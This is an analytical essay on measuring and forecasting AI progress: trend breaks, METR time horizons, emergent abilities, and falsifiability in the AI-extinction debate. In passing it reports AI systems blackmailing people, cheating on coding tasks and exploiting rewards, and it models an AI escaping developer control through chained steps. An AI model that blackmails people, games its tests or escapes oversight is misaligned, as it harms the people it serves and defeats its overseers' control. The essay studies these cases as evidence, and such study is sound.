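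AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least 100 years. Some past trends were so noisy or sparse that a jump meant little, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the trend, which AI Impacts calls "robust".

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
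|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several trends. The most famous is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

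The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate would have. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Some celebrated inventions produced no jump in the trends that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin didn't cause one in American deaths from syphilis. The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at labelling images, which the neural network AlexNet improved in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more.

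### What the base rate is worth

AI Impacts found that 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust jump at some point. It calls its figures a loose upper bound because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A random sample of technologies would probably have fewer jumps.

The rate also depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per data point. Grace reports about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would give a 1% chance of one in a decade. She also reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. A series that gets 20 new data points in a decade would then have about a 25% chance of at least one. The two figures differ because some of the trends cover thousands of years with few records. AI produces new records every few months, so the choice of figure matters a lot.

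Measuring jumps in years of progress also works badly for a trend as fast as AI's. If a quantity doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. An AI that went overnight from one-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks would be less than four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts wouldn't count the jump as substantial. A low base rate of century-sized jumps is therefore weak evidence against a hundredfold jump in AI.

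Changes in growth rate may be a better guide. Grace found relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor record, for example, progress went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, rather than a return to the old pace.

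Forecasters could have foreseen some of the jumps by watching a different series. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at thousands of miles an hour. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. Anyone following both trends, rather than just Atlantic crossing times, could have predicted that the record time for delivering a weapon across the ocean would drop sharply as soon as rockets had the range, as it did in 1957.

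In other cases, it isn't clear that the trend broke. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If one expects ships to grow exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Testing for a break

Statistical tests for a break also depend on the curve the analyst expects. For a series with a steady doubling time, analysts usually take logarithms, which turns the trend into a straight line. They can then compare the fit of one line through the whole series with the fit of two separate lines, one before the suspected break and one after.

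The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst adds up the squared distances between the points and the line. Let S be this sum for a single line, and S₁ and S₂ the sums for separate lines before and after the break. With n points and k numbers to estimate for each line (two for a straight line, its level and its slope), the test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

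Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. Suppose there are 20 points, S is 10, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 6. Then F is (4/2) / (6/16), or about 5.3. If there is no break, F exceeds 3.6 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the trend had broken.

A standard test for a break at a given date is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the series, for example because a law came into force then. Someone who looks at the graph and tests the date where it seems to bend has in effect tried every date and kept the best. If a long series has no break and an analyst searches the middle 70% of it this way, the best date will still appear significant at the 5% level roughly 40% of the time.

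Donald Andrews worked out a correction in 1993. The analyst computes F for every date except those near the ends, takes the largest value and compares it with how large that value would be by chance. For two estimated numbers and a search over the middle 70% of dates, the threshold in a long series rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9, so the F of 5.3 in the example would no longer exceed it. The threshold is different for series with a trend.

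Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to series with several breaks. Their method finds the best-fitting date for one break, then the best-fitting dates for two, and so on. It adds another break only if the fit improves by more than chance would explain. It also gives a margin of error for each date.

Neither method is much use for detecting a break that has only just happened, because both need enough points on each side to fit a line. They therefore leave out the end of the series, which matters most to people arguing about AI.

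To detect a recent break, Castle, Hendry and their co-author Jurgen Doornik look for a run of forecast errors that are all in the same direction and growing. The invented series that doubles every year until something happens in year 5 shows how this works. The table gives the gap between the actual value and the old trend, in doublings.

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
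| Level changes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Growth rate changes | −0.42 | −0.83 | −1.25 | −1.66 |
| One odd year, no break | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the new growth rate makes the errors keep growing. But growing errors can also mean that the forecaster got the old slope slightly wrong, because a small mistake in the slope adds up over time even if the trend hasn't changed. So growing errors are evidence of a break only if they grow faster than uncertainty about the old slope would explain.

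### Has METR's trend broken?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series on AI capability. It tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and uses actual attempts or expert estimates to determine how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Human working time serves as a measure of the task's difficulty, and the AI usually works several times faster.

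In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and recalculated the doubling times. The table shows them in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

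METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure combines old results for those models with new results for later ones.

The doubling time gets shorter in each row, as it would if growth were accelerating, but the intervals on the old tasks overlap for most of their length, and the figures since 2024 have no interval. METR calculated its intervals by resampling the tasks and the attempts at them. They show how much the doubling time might differ with other tasks, but they don't test whether growth changed in a particular year. The samples also overlap, since every model from 2024 onwards is in all three rows.

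The choice of starting year is less suspicious than it might seem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, found that growth since 2023 matched the longer trend to within 11%, but it already raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024. Models released after the paper are a fairer test of that possibility than the models that prompted it.

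On the new tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. If the horizon had doubled every 197 days, Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 157 minutes, just below METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes for it. Comparing two models is crude, and the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain too. Still, the comparison supports an acceleration from the old seven-month doubling time, though not to one as short as 89 days.

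METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and other software tests. So the faster pace doesn't seem to be unique to METR's tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continues for some capabilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

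If these second-hand figures are right, the doubling time is now about 110 days. That is within the January interval for models since 2023, though longer than the 89 days that suggested the most dramatic acceleration, and it gives no sign that progress has stalled. But the models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The quality of judgment is a separate series from the time horizon, so progress on it could have stalled even if the time horizon is still growing.

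### Breaks in the measure

A series can also break because somebody changes how they measure it. METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems were the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 from late 2025 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The increase between the two models was therefore about five doublings in two years on the old tasks and about six and a half on the new ones.

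METR also found a mistake in its calculations. To estimate a model's horizon, it fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty that made these curves too shallow, which raised the task length at which the strongest models' curves crossed 50%. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR 2026).

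A separate experiment shows that the method can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

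Estimates for the strongest models are the most sensitive to such choices, because few tasks are hard enough to show where those models fail. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take them eight hours or more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to just over seven hours, largely because the model had done well on a few of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for this model was 5 to 66 hours and says nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

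A test that has become too easy can therefore make progress look slower or faster than it is. When a model solves nearly every task, its percentage score flattens, but its estimated time horizon can shoot up because there is little data to limit how far out the curve crosses 50%. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

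These errors are easier to compare when converted into doublings. A 20% correction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest pace in METR's table. Dropping the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's estimate by the equivalent of about two months of progress. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress even at the fastest pace.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3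 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong too.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with METR's method, which assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated how difficulty changes with length, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that it barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

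This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about five or six minutes, and by early 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. In that time, models crossed most of the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. The flat stretch can't explain growth since early 2025, because the best models have been well beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

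Measurements of real work give shorter time horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on this work was a few hours at most, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that at 80% reliability the gap between benchmark results and actual ability widened between June and October.

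He is right about the level, but the growth rate in the table looks less gloomy. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete at a given, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. An AI can improve quickly at hard tasks it usually fails while becoming reliable only slowly.

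### Were "emergent abilities" real?

A long-running argument about measurement in AI concerns abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. They called these abilities *emergent* and said that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not have predicted them. This alarmed people worried about AI catastrophe, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

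Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
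|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise steadily while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on a large benchmark appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, improvement usually looked smooth. They also chose a scoring method harsh enough to make ordinary image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly.

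The way of scoring explains many of the sudden jumps in test performance, but perhaps not all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then improved, even with scores that gave partial credit.

Even where Schaeffer and his co-authors are right, the smooth curve helps forecasters only if they measure it. When partial success has no effect in the world, a break in an all-or-nothing score reflects a real break. If an AI had to complete 30 steps in a row to escape its developers' control, and had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it would escape about 4% of the time. At 98% per step, it would escape about 55% of the time. People counting escapes would see a sudden change, while people measuring the separate steps would have seen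 it coming, just as someone tracking the speed of rockets before 1957 would have foreseen the first satellite.

### Epoch's index

To avoid relying on any single test, Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian note that this score is harder to interpret than a length of time. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but one can still test whether the score is rising faster.

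In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch fitted two straight lines to the best score over time, joined at the date that gave the best fit, which was April 2024. With data up to December 2025, the score grew by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it, an increase of about 90%. Epoch chose the date using the same data, so this evidence has to meet Andrews's higher standard, not Chow's.

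Later results provide a cleaner test, because most of the 13 months they cover came after the data Epoch used to pick its date. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points. At the old rate, the gain would have been about 9. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster pace has therefore lasted, but it hasn't clearly increased again.

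Results from inside Anthropic look different. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research there. It found that scores on the company's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That reading no longer works once the company's unreleased models are included, because the data points keep climbing. Outsiders didn't have the data to tell a one-time jump from a change in the growth rate.

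The two findings are compatible because Epoch follows the best score from any company's models, while METR followed one company's models, including some that nobody outside the company could use. One company can speed up without the public record speeding up, at least until it releases what it has built. Outsiders also can't fully check the claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

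### How many more results would it take?

We can estimate how many new models METR would have to test before a change in the doubling time stood out from the noise. Suppose a new leading model appears every d years and the results scatter around the trend by s doublings. With n models, the standard error of the growth rate, in doublings a year, is

s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

When the number of models is large, doubling it cuts this error to about a third, because the new results also cover a longer period. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change when the old and new growth rates differ by about 2.8 standard errors.

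The table assumes one new leading model every two months. With a scatter of half a doubling, a typical result is about 40% above the trend or 30% below it. With a scatter of one doubling, which is plausible near the limit of a set of tasks, a typical result is twice or half the trend value.

| Change in doubling time | Models needed if the scatter is half a doubling | Models needed if the scatter is one doubling |
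|---|---|---|
| From 131 days to no growth at all | 5 | 8 |
| From 197 days to 89 | 6 | 9 |
| From 131 days to 89 | 8 | 13 |
| From 131 days to 110 | 15 | 24 |

These numbers are for the best case, in which we know the old growth rate exactly, we named the date of the break in advance, and the errors are independent. If we picked the date after seeing the results, we would need roughly a quarter more models. If the errors come from the tasks, testing more models on the same tasks won't remove them.

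A complete stop would be visible within about a year, so a claim that AI has hit a wall can be checked soon, as long as the tests still contain tasks that the best models fail. Smaller changes take much longer to confirm. Fifteen models at two-month intervals cover 28 months, during which the horizon would grow about 90-fold if it doubled every 131 days and about 210-fold if it doubled every 110. METR would also have to use the same tasks throughout, but the set it introduced in January 2026 was too easy for the best model by May.

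## What separates a testable forecast of a surprise from an unfalsifiable promise?

If AI progress has stalled, METR's tests could show it within about a year. The claim that AI will one day kill everyone has no such deadline. Critics call it unfalsifiable because years without a catastrophe don't count against it. There are at least three standards for judging such a claim, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions.

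### Popper, Lakatos and Bayes

Popper held that a scientific claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. But no number of white swans would refute "There is a black swan somewhere," because there could still be a black one we haven't seen.

Forecasts have the same asymmetry. One escape would refute "AI will never escape human control", but no amount of waiting can refute "AI will escape some day". The optimist's claim looks more scientific by Popper's standard only because it contains the word "never", which has no bearing on which claim is more likely. Adding a deadline removes the asymmetry, because reaching 2036 without an escape would refute "AI will escape by the end of 2035".

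An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. "There is a black swan somewhere" is unfalsifiable, but the discovery of black swans that refuted "all swans are white" also proved it true. It also matters whether a claim can never be tested or can be tested only by the event itself.

| Claim | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| Every AI system is secretly hostile and will never show it | No, because the world would look the same if it were false |
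| The first AI able to kill everyone will do so, with no warning signs beforehand | Only by building such an AI |
| AI will kill everyone by the end of 2025 | Yes, and it was false |

If only the catastrophe itself can test a claim, the claim is still meaningful and may be true, but the test comes too late to be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends studying what could lead to catastrophe, including how long AI systems can operate on their own, how quickly people notice hazardous behaviour and whether their interventions work. For example, researchers can estimate the chance that essential services recover from a specified disruption more easily than the chance of extinction. According to the paper, a final estimate of extinction risk would still depend on assumptions about steps nobody has observed.

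Lakatos thought Popper's rule was too strict, because scientists rarely abandon a good theory after one failed prediction. He judged whole *research programmes* instead. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, astronomers kept Newton's laws, which were the hard core, and adjusted the belt by assuming there was an unseen planet beyond Uranus.

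A research programme is *progressive* if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, as happened with the discovery of Neptune. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only explain facts after they are known. Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted revolution in the most industrialised countries. When revolution came in Russia instead, Marxists explained it afterwards. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it appeared that Christmas, years after his death.

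Bayesians ask how much an observation should change our minds. They divide the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true. This is the *likelihood ratio*, and

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis. A ratio of 0 is refutation in Popper's sense, where something happened that the hypothesis ruled out. Most evidence falls in between. Since the ratio always compares two hypotheses, we can't say how testable a forecast is without naming the rival forecast.

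Bayes' rule also implies that if seeing something would make you more confident, then looking for it and not finding it must make you less confident. A forecaster breaks this rule by treating an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something.

### What do ten quiet years show?

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year under a high-risk hypothesis and 0.1% under a low-risk one. Statisticians call these *hazard rates*, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet. We start with equal confidence in the two hypotheses.

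Under the high-risk hypothesis, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Under the low-risk hypothesis, it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.35, so ten quiet years lower the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50% to about 26%.

| Quiet years | Probability of the high-risk hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 11% |
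| 30 | 4% |

A single quiet year doesn't refute the high-risk hypothesis, but each one makes it less likely, and 29 of them would push its probability below 5%. Averaged over both hypotheses, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year falls from about 5% to 2.7% after ten quiet years, which is still far above 0.1%.

Yudkowsky thinks the danger begins when AI reaches a certain level of capability, so he doesn't claim that the hazard is constant. Suppose that under the high-risk hypothesis, the hazard is 0.1% a year until AI reaches that level and 10% a year from then on.

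| When AI reaches the dangerous level | Probability of the high-risk hypothesis after ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| At the start | 26% |
| After five years | 37% |
| 30% chance at the start, otherwise not within the ten years | 45% |
| Not within the ten years | 50% |

In the last row, the ten quiet years are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the quiet record favors neither. The turkey's thousand feedings likewise gave it no evidence about Thanksgiving. So "they have been warning about this for 20 years and nothing has happened" is a strong objection to a forecast that assumes a constant hazard, but a weak one if the forecast assumes a threshold.

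But a forecaster who relies on a threshold has to state it in terms other people can measure. If they raise it every time a system passes it without incident, they stay in the last row and no record can count against them.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A fierce recent argument about falsifiability concerns the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published in September 2025.

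Developers train AI systems with *gradient descent*, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps so that it scores better, instead of writing its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained this way won't end up with the goals its developers intended. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who love ice cream, a result nobody could have predicted from the selection pressure. In the same way, they argue, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has the power to get it, and its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They conclude that an AI much more capable than people would win any conflict with them and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else.

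They think the hardest part is the gap between "before" and "after". Before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, engineers can test their safety methods and survive a failure. Afterwards a failure is final, so methods tested only on weaker systems have to work on the first try.

Two pages on the book's website argue that today's helpful chatbots aren't reassuring. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* concedes that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would both act helpfully in typical cases, and says we have to look at edge cases to tell them apart. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice.

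Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call this closer to theology than science. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and their essay begins with the complaint that critics say their work will destroy the world. They say that a theory of how training shapes an AI should make predictions we can test on existing systems, without needing a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

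They also object, as Lakatos might have, that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with these facts all along.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that the fear of AI extinction is unfounded. He thinks the fear is untestable, which makes it religious speculation. He also thinks it contradicts itself, because it requires AI systems that could destroy the world and yet are so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule would derail them. An untestable claim can still be well founded, but without test results either way, we have to judge it by the reasoning behind it. The charge of contradiction does address that reasoning, but it isn't convincing, because a system could be very good at achieving its goals even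 if its developers never intended those goals.

### Is there evidence for alien drives?

The website lists six kinds of edge case, including an Anthropic model that blackmailed people, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives, and not if it's easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, so the list supports a "human drives" theory instead.

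Both can be right, because they are comparing the alien drives theory with different rivals. The probabilities here are invented.

| Theory | Chance of seeing such cases | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Human-like drives | 80% | 33% | 53% |
| Easy to make nice | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The cases favour alien drives over "easy to make nice" by 6 to 1, and human-like drives over alien ones by 4 to 3. "Easy to make nice" therefore has the least support of the three, and neither side in this exchange says the cases support it.

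Even if AI systems had human-like drives, that wouldn't be very comforting. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. says that keeping such systems safe could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been. S.K. also gives an example of behavior that is hard to call human, in which a version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them online.

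Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would AI systems that are morally similar to humans. S.K. thinks superintelligent humans would be easier to keep safe because they would retain most human instincts. The danger therefore depends more on what a system would do with much more power than on whether we call its drives alien, and the six cases provide little evidence about what it would do.

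It is also unclear whether the theory predicted these failures or only explained them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for expecting AI systems to exploit their training. In 1998, researchers reported that a program steering a simulated bicycle had learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a target and never punished for moving away. Lakatos's standard requires a theory to predict facts that rival programmes don't already predict, and any specialist in this kind of training could have expected AI systems to exploit it.

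### Could anything count against the book?

The appeal to edge cases does make the theory testable, because failing to find them would count against it. Suppose we think the theory is 50% likely to be true, and that worrying edge cases had a 90% chance of turning up if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding them raises the theory's probability to 60%, whereas looking hard and finding none would have lowered it to 20%.

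Yudkowsky would have to accept the second result to claim the first. Yet S.K. quotes him as saying that AI companies have a decent chance of getting AI-induced psychosis under control, using patches that push the weirdness further from view. If he counts the failures as evidence for his theory and their disappearance as concealment, neither outcome can count against it. He could make the theory testable by predicting, for example, that patched failures will come back whenever a system is used in a kind of situation its developers didn't train it on. If they didn't, that would count against him.

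Barnett and colleagues also think that the ordinary good behaviour of AI systems counts heavily against the book. Millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They say that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison people, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

They are right that the mere possibility of hidden malice is no evidence for it, just as the possibility that emeralds are grue is no evidence that they will turn out blue. But the comparison with a colleague who brings cookies helps their case less than it seems. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people who bring cookies, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no similar record of AI systems that became powerful enough to take over.

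S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people, so even a hostile one would have little reason to attack. The absence of attacks so far would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the quiet years before a threshold, because we would expect it whether or not models were hostile. Good behaviour by systems too weak to deceive anyone is better evidence, because they can't be pretending. It supports the view that training works on such systems, but it doesn't show that the result will last as they become more capable.

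### Does training give you what you train for?

Barnett and colleagues argue against the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think this is closer to how a brain learns, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it too.

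One commenter on the forum copy replied that developers don't choose the value of each connection, but choose a fairly simple scoring rule and update procedure, which could easily fit into DNA, and see what works. So access to every connection isn't the same as control over what the system learns. This seems correct, but it weakens the case for confident optimism more than it supports the book. Researchers can measure whether training carries over to new situations, and neither analogy can replace that measurement.

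Another weak point is the step from strange motives to human extinction. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But developers could aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which the essay argues would leave more room for error. If that's right, Yudkowsky and Soares could be correct about alien preferences but wrong that everyone dies. Their theory would then also have to predict that systems trained to follow instructions will start pursuing their own long-term goals as they become more capable.

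### Will there be only one try?

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap between AI that can't resist people and AI that can destroy them. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can see problems and correct them, as companies have done from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

S.K. answers with the plot of *AI 2027*, in which a company improves one system after another and doesn't notice that one has gone wrong, because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. The scenario shows what the optimistic argument assumes, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen. A gradual rise in capability helps only if the failures people see in weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, and if stronger systems don't hide their failures.

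The two sides make different predictions about the near future. If Barnett and colleagues are right, most safety fixes that work on one generation of AI should still work on the next, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that failures should keep returning in new forms, and more often as systems get better at recognising tests. Someone could test these predictions by measuring the share of fixes that still work in each new generation and publishing the results each time.

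The critics' forecast needs such a number as much as the book's does. Barnett and colleagues expect safety research to succeed, though they don't say it is unnecessary, as *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* notes. They haven't said how many failed fixes would change their minds, and only a disaster would plainly refute "people will always correct the problems in time". They do make one testable claim, that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems. A serious accident of a kind that no earlier system had shown would count against it.

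### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky has long answered demands for near-term predictions by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them, as in his Kasparov example. This is sometimes true. For example, nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

But superintelligence has no track record like Kasparov's, and knowing an endpoint usually implies something about the path. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the earth can also say where a telescope should find it next month, even without knowing its colour. So the reply is a fair reason for Yudkowsky not to predict which company will build a dangerous AI or in which year, but he should still predict something that his theory implies and his rivals' theories don't.

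### Why might there be no fire alarm?

Yudkowsky gives another reason not to wait for a clear signal. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students seated with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing.

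Yudkowsky thinks the students were less afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be signs that it is near, but people will always be able to argue about what those signs mean.

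Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that even insiders misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These examples show that experts can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often they are, because Yudkowsky picked cases in which the breakthrough came. Many people have also been right when they said something was 50 years away.

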